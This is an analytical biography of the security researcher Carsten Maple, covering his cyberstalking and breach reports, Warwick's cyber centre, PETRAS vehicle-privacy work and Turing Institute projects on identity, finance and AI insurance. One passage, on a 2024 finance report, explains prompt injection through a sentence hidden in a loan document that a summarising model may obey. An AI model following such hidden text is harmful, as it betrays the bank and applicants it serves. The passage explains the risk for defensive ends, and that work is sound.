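# Carsten Maple: a professional biography

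## Who is Carsten Maple, and how did he come to cyber security?

Carsten Maple is a computer scientist who works on the security of networked systems. He is Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering in WMG (formerly Warwick Manufacturing Group), a department of the University of Warwick in England. He took his degrees in mathematics, then spent more than a decade at the University of Luton and its successor, the University of Bedfordshire. There he turned to security, co-writing two reports, one on data breaches and one on cyberstalking.

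Two speaker biographies from about 2025, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Carsten Maple* and one for the Singapore FinTech Festival, list his current posts and agree on most of them. Maple leads Warwick's government-recognised centre for cyber security research, is a Professor and Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, and directs research innovation at EDGE-AI, a national research hub. He is also a research affiliate of Cambridge's Judge Business School and was a visitor at the university's Computer Laboratory for 2025-2026, an appointment that has presumably ended by December 2026.

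Speakers usually supply their own biographical notes, which stay online for years. An undated Cambridge profile, CSaP's *Professor Carsten Maple*, lists him as Warwick's Deputy Pro-Vice-Chancellor for North America and credits him with over 250 papers. Both later biographies omit that office and credit him with over 450 papers. His central post is easier to confirm because the University of Warwick's *Cyber Security* lists him as principal investigator of the research centre.

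### What the titles mean

The centre's full name is the NCSC-EPSRC Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the main UK public funder of engineering research. Together they recognise universities for the scale and quality of their cyber security research.

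Maple's biographies describe him as both a principal investigator and a co-investigator. A principal investigator leads a funded project and answers to the funder for it, while a co-investigator shares the work under that lead. GASA lists him as principal investigator of the Warwick centre and co-investigator of PETRAS, a consortium of universities that studies the security of everyday objects connected to networks.

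Warwick's researchers in cyber systems engineering study vehicle controls, building management, city infrastructure, industrial control and medical devices. All of these run on software and exchange data, so an attacker who gets into the software may be able to stop a production line or interfere with a patient's treatment. The engineer's job is to protect the whole system, including the people who use it. The University of Warwick's *Secure Cyber Systems* describes a group of over 25 researchers and practitioners who develop ways to build systems that stay safe, secure and resilient "in distributed and hostile environments". Resilience here means that a system keeps working, or recovers, when part of it fails or is attacked. The group's work on resilience ranges from mathematics to writing policy.

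### Mathematics at Leicester, computing at Luton

The fullest dated account of Maple's early career is *Professor Carsten Maple*, a January 2014 biography from the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing (CPHC), a UK association whose committee he sat on in 2011. He received a BSc in Mathematics from the University of Leicester in 1994 and his PhD in 1998.

The doctorate had nothing to do with security. Maple (1998), in *A special numerical method for solving Hamiltonian eigenproblems*, developed an algorithm for a class of differential equations. His way into the class was through Sturm–Liouville problems, which have the form

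$$-(p\,y')' + q\,y = \lambda\,w\,y$$

on an interval, with a condition on the solution $y$ at each end. Here $p$, $q$ and $w$ are known functions, and the task is to find the numbers $\lambda$, the eigenvalues, for which a solution other than zero exists. For a vibrating string the eigenvalues fix the notes it can sound. A standard way to compute them is to step along the interval from one end to the other. High eigenvalues are awkward for such methods because their solutions oscillate quickly, like high overtones, and the computer needs many small steps to follow them.

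Such a problem can be rewritten as a linear Hamiltonian system, a set of paired first-order equations that can also represent some higher-order equations. Maple analysed whether his algorithm converges on the right answer and how it performs when $\lambda$ is large. He also proposed another algorithm for finding the high eigenvalues of general Sturm–Liouville problems. *Solving Hamiltonian systems arising from ODE eigenproblems* (Maple and Marletta, 2000) appeared in the journal *Numerical Algorithms*. It remained a specialist paper, and one mathematics index lists five later works that cite it, including a study of deformed atomic nuclei.

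Maple joined the University of Luton in 1998 as a lecturer in computer science and became a senior lecturer the same year. He was a principal lecturer by 2002 and became Professor of Applicable Computing in 2004, six years after his doctorate. The University of Bedfordshire replaced Luton in 2006, and he went on to head its computer science department. In 2010 he became Pro Vice-Chancellor for Research and Enterprise, a senior management post, so he did the cyberstalking work described below while also running the university's research.

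The 2014 biography also lists two professorships in China, one of them in "one of the top two control engineering departments" there. A 2011 biography lists the same two posts, but neither names the universities, gives dates or makes clear whether the posts were visiting, honorary or salaried. The biographies from about 2025 omit them. Control engineering, which deals with keeping machines and processes within set limits, would fit his later work on vehicles and industrial systems.

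### The turn to security

Maple was publishing on security by about 2003, well before either report. The University of Bedfordshire submitted *Cyberstalking countermeasures adopted by Government bodies* to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. In it, the university counts ten articles by Maple from the four years before 2007 on trust and security in distributed systems, which spread computing over many machines. In 2007 he and two co-authors published a study of community wireless networks in the journal *Informatica*. It was mostly about reliability and protocols, but also covered identity theft, malicious lockouts and forms of electronic harassment.

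Universities write these submissions to win credit for their research, and Bedfordshire presents the move from wireless networks to data breaches to cyberstalking as a single programme. The dates support that order, but it is unclear how far anyone planned it.

The first of the two reports appeared in January 2010. In *UK security breach investigations report*, Maple and Phillips (2010) analysed break-ins that the forensic team of 7Safe, a computer security firm, had investigated over the previous 18 months. Alan Phillips was the firm's chief executive. According to Global Security Mag's announcement, *UK Security Breach Investigations Report 2010 Published* (2010), 7Safe carried out the more than 60 investigations and Maple analysed the anonymised data.

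The report's selling point was its use of forensic investigations, when most studies of breaches relied on questionnaires. A company answering a questionnaire may not know how the intruder got in, or may prefer not to admit it, whereas a forensic investigator works from the evidence left on the machines. Maple and Phillips found that organisations commonly neglected the same areas. A high percentage of web applications were insecure, and Bedfordshire highlighted their weakness to malware and SQL injection. In an SQL injection attack, the intruder types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a search box, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which can then return customers' records. Bedfordshire concluded from the report that developers, who are responsible for fixing such flaws, needed to be educated about them.

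Sixty-odd cases from one firm cannot support Phillips's claim that the report "reveals what is really happening in the UK". They cover organisations that discovered a breach and then hired 7Safe, so they miss the breaches that nobody noticed and those that other firms handled. Maple and Phillips acknowledged that the sample was small. They also described the investigators as independent, which is true of their relationship to the victims but less so of their relationship to the report, since 7Safe published it and 7Safe's chief executive co-wrote it. The findings are good evidence of how particular attacks succeeded, but weak evidence of how often each kind occurred nationally.

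Maple's own biographies differ on whether he wrote it alone. Those from 2011 and 2014 call him "the author", while GASA's correctly calls him "co-author". Accounts of the police role also differ. Bedfordshire described the work as an investigation for the Serious Organised Crime Agency, then the national body against organised crime, whereas the biographies mention only support from that agency and the Police Central e-crime Unit.

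### Cyberstalking and the ECHO survey

According to Bedfordshire, the breach work convinced the university that cyberstalking deserved its own study, because criminals who could hide their tracks and fake their identities to steal data could do the same to torment a person. Emma Short, a psychologist there, had already been working on harassment by text message.

Maple wrote the National Centre for Cyberstalking Research's report *Cyberstalking in the United Kingdom* (2011) with Short and the statistician Antony Brown. His biographies call it *Cyberstalking in the UK* and name the same backers: the Network for Surviving Stalking, a charity for victims, which commissioned it, and the Crown Prosecution Service, which supported it. The report contains the results of a pilot survey called ECHO (Electronic Communication Harassment Observation).

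The charity asked visitors to its website to fill in the questionnaire. Between September 2010 and March 2011, 353 people did so, including 240 women and 109 men, aged from 14 to 74. The researchers chose not to define stalking for them because legal and academic definitions differ. They asked about harassment, then used further questions to establish whether it was repeated and whether it caused fear. Harassment through electronic communication was reported by 324 respondents, and the percentages below refer to them.

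| Reported by harassed respondents | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt fear | 80.9% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Felt distress | 94.1% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| Main fear: damage to reputation | 34.3% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Main fear: physical injury to self | 23.8% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Some change to their lives | 87.7% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Severe anxiety on a screening test | 36.4% | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| All three groups of post-traumatic stress symptoms | 34.9% | 36.8% | 33.8% |

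Over half of the victims (54%) had first met their harasser offline, and about one in five had suffered harassment that began and stayed online. Nearly three quarters had faced it through more than one medium, such as email, texts and social networks. About 4% had lost a job or suffered a demotion because of it. Countermeasures mostly failed: the most effective, changing a mobile number, helped in 31.9% of cases, and reporting to an authority helped in 30.2%. Some 61% had received no support at all. (The report gives that last figure as 69.5% of women and 56% of men, which cannot average 61% in a sample with more than twice as many women. The two numbers have probably changed places.)

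The sample limits the conclusions that can be drawn from these percentages. People who visit a stalking charity's website are often looking for help, and those in the worst trouble have the most reason to answer a long questionnaire. The finding that 92% of respondents had suffered harassment therefore applies only to people who use the site, and can't be extended to the rest of the country. The centre listed prevalence among the project's aims, but this design could not measure it. Estimates of prevalence also depend heavily on method. Alkhateeb, Epiphaniou and colleagues (2016) cite a range from 3.2% to 82%, depending on the setting and the criteria.

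The same caution applies to the most striking result, on post-traumatic stress. Respondents completed a standard checklist of 17 symptoms, which flags people who may have the disorder, but a diagnosis would need a clinician. Maple, Short and Brown compared their result with a usual rate of 5-10% after trauma and called it comparable to the aftermath of sexual assault and combat. In their conclusions they went further and wrote that victims of severe electronic harassment "suffer from" the disorder. That same year, Short and a Bedfordshire colleague, Bawa, wrote more cautiously in *Cyberstalking* that victims "report symptoms".

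Comparisons between respondents are somewhat more reliable, since they all joined the survey in the same way. Victims whom a harasser had reached in more than two environments showed significantly more distress and fear. The researchers suggested that a more determined harasser may use more channels, or that the victim may suffer more because there is no escape. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also found no significant difference in psychological scores between people who had faced their harasser in person and people who only feared that they would. With a few hundred respondents, this does not prove that the two experiences are equally harmful, but it counts against the idea that harassment is trivial until the harasser appears in person. A self-selected sample is enough to show that serious harm occurs and deserves attention.

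### Maple's part in the centre

Short and Bawa date the National Centre for Cyberstalking Research to 2011, which would make the survey that carries its name slightly older than the centre. The centre brought together computer security, psychology and law. The survey's findings came out at a debate on 7 July 2011, and Baroness Howe hosted the official launch at the House of Lords on 20 October. Maple and Short were directors that year.

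Short deserves more credit than Maple for the survey itself. She started ECHO and designed the pilot's structure with the charity, drawing on an earlier questionnaire by Lorraine Sheridan, a psychologist who specialises in stalking. Maple was first author of the report and one of its main presenters. His slides for one talk, which the government published under his name in *The Impact of Cyberstalking*, credit the work jointly to Short and Brown. He and Short also took the findings to a parliamentary inquiry into stalking law in July 2011.

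The University of Bedfordshire's *Projects and Surveys* gives 11 April 2011 as the start date of the survey's pilot, which is after the closing date in the report. The report's dates are more credible, because Maple and Short were already presenting results that month, at the start of National Stalking Awareness Week. The April date may belong to a second round, since *Modes of Cyberstalking and Cyberharassment*, by Brown, Gibson and Short, uses 278 responses from an ECHO survey that ran from 2011 to 2014.

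Maple worked on at least one more study of the subject, as the last of four authors on *The Impact of Cyberstalking*, by Short, Linford and colleagues. The study turned from percentages to victims' own accounts of what had happened to them, because earlier research had been largely quantitative. By April 2015, the University of Bedfordshire was introducing Short as the centre's director in *How to recognise the signs of cyberstalking*.

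## What has he led at Warwick and in PETRAS?

Maple moved from Bedfordshire to Warwick between January 2014 and July 2015. CPHC's biography from January 2014 places him at Bedfordshire, while the University of Warwick's press release of 2 July 2015, *GCHQ backs WMG Masters in Cyber Security*, lists him as Director of Cyber Research and Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering. He probably arrived after early March 2014, because WMG had just announced five appointments and Times Higher Education's *Warwick WMG recruits new talent* (2014) includes Tim Watson, as a professorial fellow in cyber security, but not Maple. WMG recruited nine people in a year. Its chairman, Lord Bhattacharyya, believed that research needed a "critical mass" of people, laboratories and equipment to have a big impact.

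### Watson's centre and Maple's centre

Watson and Maple directed different cyber security centres at Warwick. Watson was director of the WMG Cyber Security Centre, which belonged to one department, by September 2014, as Alsop reported in *Trustworthy Software Initiative to be based at WMG's Cyber Security Centre* (2014). Maple was its director of research. In April 2017, Maple became director of the Academic Centre of Excellence, which covers the whole university. Watson was still running the WMG centre then, and the university described it as one of the leading research groups within the new centre.

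In July 2015 GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, certified two master's degrees from the WMG centre, an existing MSc in Cyber Security Management and an MSc in Cyber Security Engineering that was still being planned. The assessors looked for well-defined, appropriate content and a high standard of teaching. Ten centres in the country held the certificate. Warwick attributed its success to its work with industry, its staff's international experience and its support for students. Maple welcomed the award on the centre's behalf, but the university did not credit him with designing either course.

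### What recognition requires and brings

The University of Warwick's *UK Government’s National Cyber Security Centre declares Warwick an official Academic Centre* named Maple as director of its Academic Centre of Excellence, which Ben Gummer, then Minister for the Cabinet Office, announced on 3 April 2017. The scheme began in 2012 with eight universities, according to the NCSC's *Developing our capability in cyber security* (2020). Warwick was the fourteenth to join, according to the government's guidance page *Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research* (2014, last updated 2020).

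When the University of Manchester won the same status, it set out the four standards a university has to meet, which mostly concern strengths the university already has. A university's leaders must commit to investing in cyber security research. The university also needs a critical mass of academics doing leading-edge work, a proven record of high-impact research, and steady funding from several sources. The Boar (2017), Warwick's student newspaper, listed much the same standards when Warwick qualified.

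In return, the university gets a quality mark and can bid for research funding, as New Electronics' *Universities recognised as centres of excellence for cyber security research* noted of a later intake. It is also listed in the NCSC's brochure, which is meant to help "potential customers" find the right researchers. Maple's appointment therefore made him the public face of all Warwick's cyber security research. Nobody has announced a fixed budget to go with the title.

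The status lasts for a set term. The NCSC and EPSRC ran a new assessment in 2024, and Northumbria University (2024) reported that 21 universities had passed. The University of Kent described the process as competitive and gave January 2029 as the end of the new term. Warwick is almost certainly one of the 21, since it held an event under the centre's name in July 2024, after the results were out, and still claims the status on its web pages.

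### Who belongs to the centre

In 2017 the university named WMG, Politics and International Studies, Computer Science and Warwick Business School as the centre's main departments. Its current list includes Engineering and Statistics but not the Business School. The University of Warwick's *Our People* lists 17 members, with Maple first. Eight work in Computer Science and only two, Maple and Gregory Epiphaniou, in WMG. Most members therefore answer to other heads of department, so leading the centre must largely mean coordinating their work. Warwick coordinates the work through its Cyber Security Global Research Priority, a programme for cross-departmental research.

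At the launch, Maple said he wanted Warwick to become "the world's leading single institution multidisciplinary research group" in the field. In the 2020 brochure, the aim was to be "a world-leading" one. The university's entry in the brochure lists more than 100 funded projects over the previous four years. They include work on detecting passengers who are hiding their intentions, which Maple was to take forward with Chang-Tsun Li and Victor Sanchez-Silva, and Matt Spencer's study of how security professionals come to trust one another's knowledge.

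Later claims of growth are harder to assess. The University of Warwick's *Post Event Summary Report for ACE-CSR Summer Event* (2024) says the centre tripled its recruitment of PhD students "in recent years" and doubled its funding for competitive projects, but it gives no starting figures or dates. The event gives a better idea of the centre's range. Maple opened the event and chaired a panel of security practitioners. Yi Yu, a statistician, spoke on differential privacy, a way of releasing useful statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person, and Feng Hao presented a new method for logging in with a password.

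The participants also rated their own knowledge lowest in law and regulation, and many lacked expertise in network and software security, which are core technical subjects. The audience included people from industry and government, so these ratings don't measure the expertise of the centre's staff.

Within WMG, the Secure Cyber Systems Research Group now does much of this work. Some members develop tests of how well machine-learning models withstand deliberate manipulation, with uses in the nuclear and space sectors. Others look for ways to check a person's identity or process a payment while disclosing as little information as possible. The University of Warwick does not name a head in its description of the group. WMG also has a laboratory that tests products for the Internet of Things, the networked everyday objects that PETRAS studies. The university calls the laboratory the first in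 the UK to test the security and resilience of these products from end to end.

### The North America post

Maple became Deputy Pro-Vice-Chancellor for North America, a management job outside security, on 1 August 2019. Dixon Walter's *Movers and Shakers August 2019* (2019), a recruitment firm's round-up of university appointments, gives the date. The job was to lead Warwick's strategy in the region, according to CSaP's profile.

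He no longer holds the post. The University of Warwick's *International Executive* lists Mohan Balasubramanian, a cell biologist, as deputy for the Americas, and does not list Maple. The date of the handover is less clear. The university's *New Deputy Pro-Vice-Chancellor*, which announced Balasubramanian's appointment, quotes Michael Scott as Pro-Vice-Chancellor (International), an office Scott took up in September 2023, according to the university's *Pro-Vice-Chancellor (International)*. Balasubramanian therefore cannot have started before then, but Maple may have stepped down earlier if the post was empty for a time.

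### PETRAS

Maple has done much of his work on the Internet of Things through PETRAS, which stands for privacy, ethics, trust, reliability, acceptability and security. It began as a research hub, which the digital economy minister, Ed Vaizey, confirmed on 6 January 2016. University College London (UCL) led the hub, as ITPro's *Government launches new IoT research hub* reported, and UCL's Jeremy Watson was its director. WMG's announcement, carried by EuropaWire (2016), described a three-year programme involving nine universities and more than 47 partners from industry and the public sector. EPSRC gave £9.8 million, and contributions from partners were to bring the total to about £23 million.

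The figures changed later, and in March 2019 a second body, the PETRAS National Centre of Excellence, followed the hub.

| Body | Date of the figures | Universities | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hub | January 2016, at launch | 9 | £9.8 million from EPSRC; about £23 million in all |
| Research hub | September 2019, looking back | 11 | £9.7 million from EPSRC; about £23 million in all |
| National Centre of Excellence | March and April 2019, at launch | 11 or 12 | £13.8 million |

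The hub seems to have gained two universities. The £0.1 million difference in the grant is too small to matter. The National Centre's funding figure comes from Cardiff University's *Key Cardiff role in £14m UK IoT Security Centre* (2019). Global Government Forum's *UK launches ‘edge computing’ centre* (2019) gives 11 universities at the opening on 28 March, while Digital Watch's *UK launches national IoT research centre* puts the number at 12 research institutions. TechSPARK named ten universities, including Warwick. Adding UCL, where the centre opened, and Imperial College London, which supplied its deputy director, would make 12. The count of 11 may leave out UCL because it was the host.

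Maple led Privacy and Trust, one of the hub's five research themes. Each theme had a technical lead and a social science lead, and Maple was the technical lead, according to a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. Warwick shared the theme with Oxford. At the hub's launch, he argued that if people and companies lost trust in connected devices, business and society would suffer, so researchers had to examine how the devices store, transmit and use data. The hub's first 17 projects included large experiments at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, work on the security of body sensors and implants, and a study of whether smart meters could put a home at risk.

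The hub also grouped its projects by application into what it called constellations. Maple became technical lead for two of them, "Control Systems and Supply Chains" and "Transport and Mobility". Warwick was one of the lead universities for the control systems constellation from the beginning, but Surrey, Lancaster and Imperial led the transport constellation in January 2016, so Maple probably took on that role later.

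Transport then became his main responsibility in the National Centre, where, according to CSaP, he leads on Transport and Mobility. PETRAS groups its projects by research problem, such as securing devices at the edge of a network, and by sector, such as health, farming or transport. Each project addresses at least one problem and applies its results in at least one sector. The centre uses sectors to bring findings together and give outsiders a point of contact, so leading a sector does not mean running every project in it. Other Warwick researchers have led PETRAS projects, including Arshad Jhumka, whose project examined whether different users can safely share small computers placed close to the devices they serve.

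In transport, PETRAS sets the problem of managing the identity of moving objects while protecting privacy. A vehicle has to prove to unfamiliar recipients that its messages are genuine, but if it reveals too much about its identity, anyone listening can track it. Maple had already led a project on this problem.

### The vehicle demonstrator

Maple led the IoT Transport and Mobility Demonstrator, which ran from August 2018 to May 2019 on a grant from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. The project aimed to test four techniques developed in the PETRAS hub on real vehicles and roadside equipment. Matthew Bradbury, a research fellow who worked on it, describes it in *IoT Transport and Mobility Demonstrator*. Maple and Bradbury wrote the technical report, also titled *IoT Transport and Mobility Demonstrator* (2019), with Miles Elsden, Haitham Cruickshank, Hu Yuan, Chen Gu and Phillip Asuquo.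 WMG worked with organisations including the University of Surrey, Honda, BT, Network Rail, Ordnance Survey and the engineering firm Costain.

Connected vehicles exchange messages with one another and with roadside units. To show that a message is genuine, the sender attaches a digital signature computed with a secret private key, which the receiver checks with the matching public key. This stops an impostor from inventing a vehicle, but it also creates a privacy problem. If a car uses the same public key all day, an eavesdropper with receivers along the road can match the key at each point and reconstruct the journey.

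Group signatures deal with this by proving only that the sender belongs to a group. They suit a platoon, a line of vehicles driving closely together, because each vehicle needs to know that a message came from inside the platoon but not which member sent it. However, Bradbury explains that the signature would contain a public key for the group, so an eavesdropper could still track the group over time.

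The team's remedy was to build a timestamp into the signature. In simplified form,

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k, m, \tau)$$

where $k$ is the vehicle's secret key, $m$ is the message and $\tau$ is a timestamp that changes every ten minutes. The University of Warwick's *Cyber security of Connected Autonomous Vehicles trialled*, a release of September 2019, gives the example of a vehicle that sends exactly the same message at 10:00 and at 10:10. The key and the message are unchanged, but $\tau$ is new, so the signature is different and the eavesdropper cannot tell that both came from one vehicle. All members of the group use the same timestamp at any moment. If each had its own, the timestamp would itself pick out a vehicle.

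The scheme provides long-term protection, but it does not guarantee the same protection for two messages sent at 10:01 and 10:09, which carry the same timestamp. A signature also cannot hide what the message itself reveals. If a lone car on an empty road broadcasts its position every second, an eavesdropper can link the positions regardless of the signature.

Prioritised authentication addresses a shortage of computing power. A vehicle's computer can check only a limited number of message signatures a second. Suppose, for illustration, that it can check 100 each second while 150 messages arrive. The backlog grows by 50 a second, so after ten seconds a new message has 500 ahead of it and waits five seconds. A car at motorway speed covers about 150 metres in that time. Heavy traffic could cause such a backlog, and so could an attacker who sends many messages with false signatures.

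The team's software gave each incoming message a priority value and queued it, so that the vehicle checked the most important messages first. This stops an urgent message from waiting behind trivial ones, though it does not raise the number of checks per second. How well it works depends on the rule for setting priorities. The software has to rank a message before checking its signature, using information that may be false, and an attacker who knew the rule could write messages to score highly.

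The other two techniques concern where the keys come from. A vehicle communicating with another for the first time needs the other's public key, and may have only moments to get it. A request to a distant data centre passes through several stages of a network, each of which adds delay. The team instead spread the key server across roadside computers, which can respond sooner. This probably leaves the operator with many roadside machines to protect instead of a few in a guarded building.

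In the fourth technique, the roadside servers also periodically issued vehicles with new identities, called pseudonyms. These let a receiver recognise the same car briefly, as it may need to at a junction, but not all day. Group signatures hide individual members altogether. Warwick concluded that vehicles might need both methods because each is useful in different situations. Pseudonyms protect a driver from eavesdroppers, but whoever issues them may still be able to link the old and new identities.

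The team tested at the Warwick and Surrey campuses and at Millbrook Proving Ground, a vehicle test track in Bedfordshire. Bradbury's videos from Millbrook show prioritised authentication and group signatures. In both, stationary roadside units represent parked vehicles, so the traffic was partly simulated. The team demonstrated all four techniques at Warwick on 21 February 2019, took the equipment to the House of Lords the same month, and presented the research at a conference on the Internet of Things in May.

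Warwick announced that the tests had "improved" the security, privacy and safety of connected vehicles. Its release includes no measurements, such as how much sooner keys arrived from the roadside or how many false messages the priority queue could absorb. The demonstrations are good evidence that the techniques run on real equipment outdoors, but much weaker evidence that they would work on a crowded motorway or against a determined attacker. Maple called the work "the first major step" and said that tests with different types of attack were still to be done.

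The recommendations follow from those gaps. In the technical report, the team proposed ways to make it easier for researchers to start and carry out security testing in real environments. A later summary, which drew on comments from the House of Lords presentation, called for more communications infrastructure and for tests over 5G, the mobile standard that operators were then introducing. It also recommended that researchers be able to try different cyberattacks on vehicles and roadside units.

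By 2020 Warwick had joined AirQKD, a BT-led £8 million project to bring quantum key distribution to connected and autonomous vehicles. The university's entry in the NCSC brochure presents the project as building on Warwick's earlier work in secure vehicle communications. In quantum key distribution, two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging very faint pulses of light. An eavesdropper who measures the pulses disturbs them and so risks detection.

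## What does he do at the Alan Turing Institute, and how did he come to work on AI?

Maple came to AI through security and privacy. His earliest known project at the Alan Turing Institute began in 2020 and deals with national identity systems. The next was a project on AI in banking, where he leads the work on security and privacy. By the end of 2025, he had also joined a project on insuring AI and co-written a survey of ways to control language models through their internal workings.

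### The fellowship

A Turing Fellow keeps a university post and works at the institute part of the time. The University of Leeds' *Researchers secure Fellowships with The Alan Turing Institute* gives a term of two years, while the University of Exeter's *Exeter joined the prestigious The Alan Turing Institute in 2018* describes fellowships of 12 months from October 2021. The fellowship isn't rare, as Warwick alone had 37 fellows in one academic year, according to India Education Diary's *University of Warwick names 37 researchers who become Turing Fellows*. The title of Turing Fellow is partly an honour, so Maple's projects are better evidence of what he does at the institute.

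It is unclear when his fellowship began. An undated FinTech Global biography calls him a Fellow and values his identity project at $5 million, so it was probably written before the project's second grant in June 2024. The 2025 biographies still list the fellowship. Warwick's 2026 announcements mention only his chair, but so did those in 2025, so the omission is weak evidence that the fellowship has ended. Five Exeter academics kept their fellowships through existing roles and projects at the institute. Maple may have done the same, since his identity grant runs until about mid-2027.

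### The sums in his biographies

His biographies attach a sum of money to three projects. Each sum is for a whole partnership, of which Warwick is only one member.

| Project | Led by | Sum in Maple's biographies | Sum in announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital identity | Maple and Jon Crowcroft | $5 million, later $9 million | $5.1 million, then $4 million |
| AI in finance (FAIR) | Lukasz Szpruch | £13 million | None for this project alone |
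| AI assurance and insurance (AI2) | Lukasz Szpruch | £3 million | £2 million |

The funding figures for the identity work are consistent. The Gates Foundation had invested $5.1 million by June 2024 (UKTN, 2024), and the renewal brought the total to $9.1 million.

The £13 million for FAIR is harder to confirm. Electronics Cooling's *Digital roads among eight new Prosperity Partnerships* (2021) puts the total investment in FAIR and seven other projects at almost £60 million, an average of about £7.4 million each. £13 million is therefore possible, but it would make FAIR one of the larger projects. The University of Edinburgh, which leads AI2, gives a figure of £2 million for it in *£2 million project to develop insurance for AI risks*. Maple's £3 million may include partner contributions that Edinburgh leaves out.

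### Digital identity

The institute announced the first Gates grant on 29 April 2020, for four years of work to improve the privacy and security of national digital identity systems. About one billion people have no officially recognised identification, according to World Bank figures cited in Identity Week's *Alan Turing Institute partners to research new identity systems*. Without it, they may be unable to open a bank account or claim public support.

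A national identity system can help these people, but it also creates a new danger. If banks, clinics and employers all check people against one database, a thief who breaks into it gets the whole population's details, and the operator may be able to see which services each person uses. The theft is worse if the database holds fingerprints, because people can't change those as they would a password. Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, called biometrics "not a panacea at all" in the slides for a February 2021 talk, *Trustworthy National Digital Identity Systems*. He listed the Philippines, Rwanda, Tunisia and Nigeria as case studies. The project's partners included the World Bank and MOSIP, which develops open-source software for national identity systems.

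DIGIT reported that the second grant, for three years, widened the work to include data exchange, digital credentials and electronic signatures. The researchers also planned to look for threats to these systems and to find ways for one country to trust identities that another has issued.

The University of Warwick's *Secure Cyber Systems Projects* describes the key problem as the lack of trustworthiness that identity systems "may be perceived to have". The systems also need to be secure. If people came to trust a system that remained insecure, they would be worse off, because they would give it more of their data. The project's plans to find threats and assess systems address this need for security.

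According to Biometric Update's *Turing extends digital ID research to DPI with $4M Gates Foundation grant*, the institute also claimed in its announcement that better digital public infrastructure can accelerate economic growth by 20 to 30 percent. This presumably means that an economy growing at 5% a year could grow at 6% or 6.5%. The claim is a general argument for investing in such infrastructure and doesn't show what this project has achieved.

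### AI in finance

FAIR, the Framework for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Industry, is a partnership between the institute and the bank HSBC, with EPSRC funding. The University of Oxford's *FAIR* dates it from 1 December 2021 to 30 November 2026, so it has probably just ended. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh is the principal investigator. GASA lists Maple as a co-investigator, and Singapore FinTech Festival lists him as the lead for security and privacy.

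The project started from the observation that the usual principles for trustworthy AI conflict with each other. Banks might spot a danger to the whole financial system sooner if they pooled their data, but the pooled data would attract thieves. To find out whether a lending model discriminates, a bank may have to collect more sensitive data about its customers. A bank that explains exactly how it scores loan applications helps honest applicants, but it also shows fraudsters what to fake. According to the Oxford description, researchers can only settle such conflicts within a particular business, where they know the drawbacks of each choice.

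Maple was one of two corresponding authors on FAIR's report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Finance* (Maple, Sabuncuoglu et al., 2024) combined a literature survey with a workshop. Researchers from the institute and HSBC carried out the survey in the last quarter of 2023. They sent their findings to 43 people from banks, insurers, regulators, consultancies, law and government, who then met to answer questions through a polling app and discuss them. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and the team sorted the notes and answers into themes.

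Of the participants, 52% used language models for tasks such as summarising text, and 35% did not use them at all. Most said financial institutions already used the models internally for customer communication, financial analysis, and safety work such as detecting fraud. In customer communication, institutions mostly used them to train staff and rarely to deal directly with the public. Investment banking and similar services were behind, but most participants expected them to adopt the models within two years.

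Nearly all participants chose legal and reputational harm as the most likely and most serious harm. Almost half worried about privacy. They were less worried about false statements, as long as a person checked the output. But they also feared that people would rely on the models and check less carefully. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because a human check only helps if the person is paying attention. Only 19% rated their employer's guidelines as highly adequate.

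Percentages from 43 invited people can't represent the whole industry, and reading the survey's list of risks beforehand may have influenced their answers. The workshop is more useful as a record of what informed people in British finance worried about in early 2024.

The section on security is closest to Maple's own field. One of the main risks it covers is prompt injection, which resembles the SQL injection in his 2010 breach report. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications, and an applicant hides the sentence "recommend approval" in a document. The model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden sentence. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but language models don't separate the two as cleanly.

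The report is less convincing on open and closed models. Maple and his co-authors wrote that closed models are more secure because most officially signed models are closed. A signature proves who released a model and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed model can still leak data or obey an injected command. In their recommendations, they take a more favourable view of open models, which a bank can run and test on its own computers without sending customers' data to a supplier.

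They concluded that even the best language models were "not yet suited to automate material decision-making" and should stay in low-risk internal uses. They were judging the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the conclusion may not apply to later models. They also called for firms to share incidents and test results, and for internationally harmonised rules.

In June 2025 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, a collaboration with FAIR and a French research programme that also covers uses, harms and responsible adoption. In November 2025 Maple and Anita Khadka began RAISE-Fin, a 12-month EPSRC-funded project with Khadka as principal investigator. According to the University of Warwick's *WMG launches new project to tackle responsible AI in financial services* (2025), the Warwick team would give language models realistic prompts about matters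 such as investments and credit scores, and develop ways to detect invented answers. Colleagues at Coventry would compare the law in the UK, EU and US, and those at Keele would turn the risks into checks that firms can build into their procedures. RAISE-Fin directly continued the work of the 2024 report, which had asked for benchmarks of this kind.

### Insuring AI

AI2 (Assurance and Insurance for Artificial Intelligence) brings together the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Oxford and the insurance group AXA. The University of Warwick's *New partnership to develop insurance for AI risks* (2025) announced it on 15 July 2025. The partners want to audit AI systems for accuracy, bias and privacy, and use the results to price insurance against the systems' failure. Maple's colleagues at WMG work on AI in transport, manufacturing and energy infrastructure, and on how assurance should affect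 premiums.

Ignoring costs and profit, an insurer's premium has to cover the expected loss,

$$\text{premium} \approx p \times L$$

where $p$ is the chance of a failure during the year and $L$ is what the failure would cost. Suppose that a failure would cost a factory £1 million and that the insurer, knowing little about the system, puts the chance at 2%. The premium is then £20,000. If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the premium falls to £10,000, and the factory has a reason to spend up to £10,000 a year on making its system safer. Maple made this argument when the project began: lower premiums would make safer AI an economic benefit as well as a social one.

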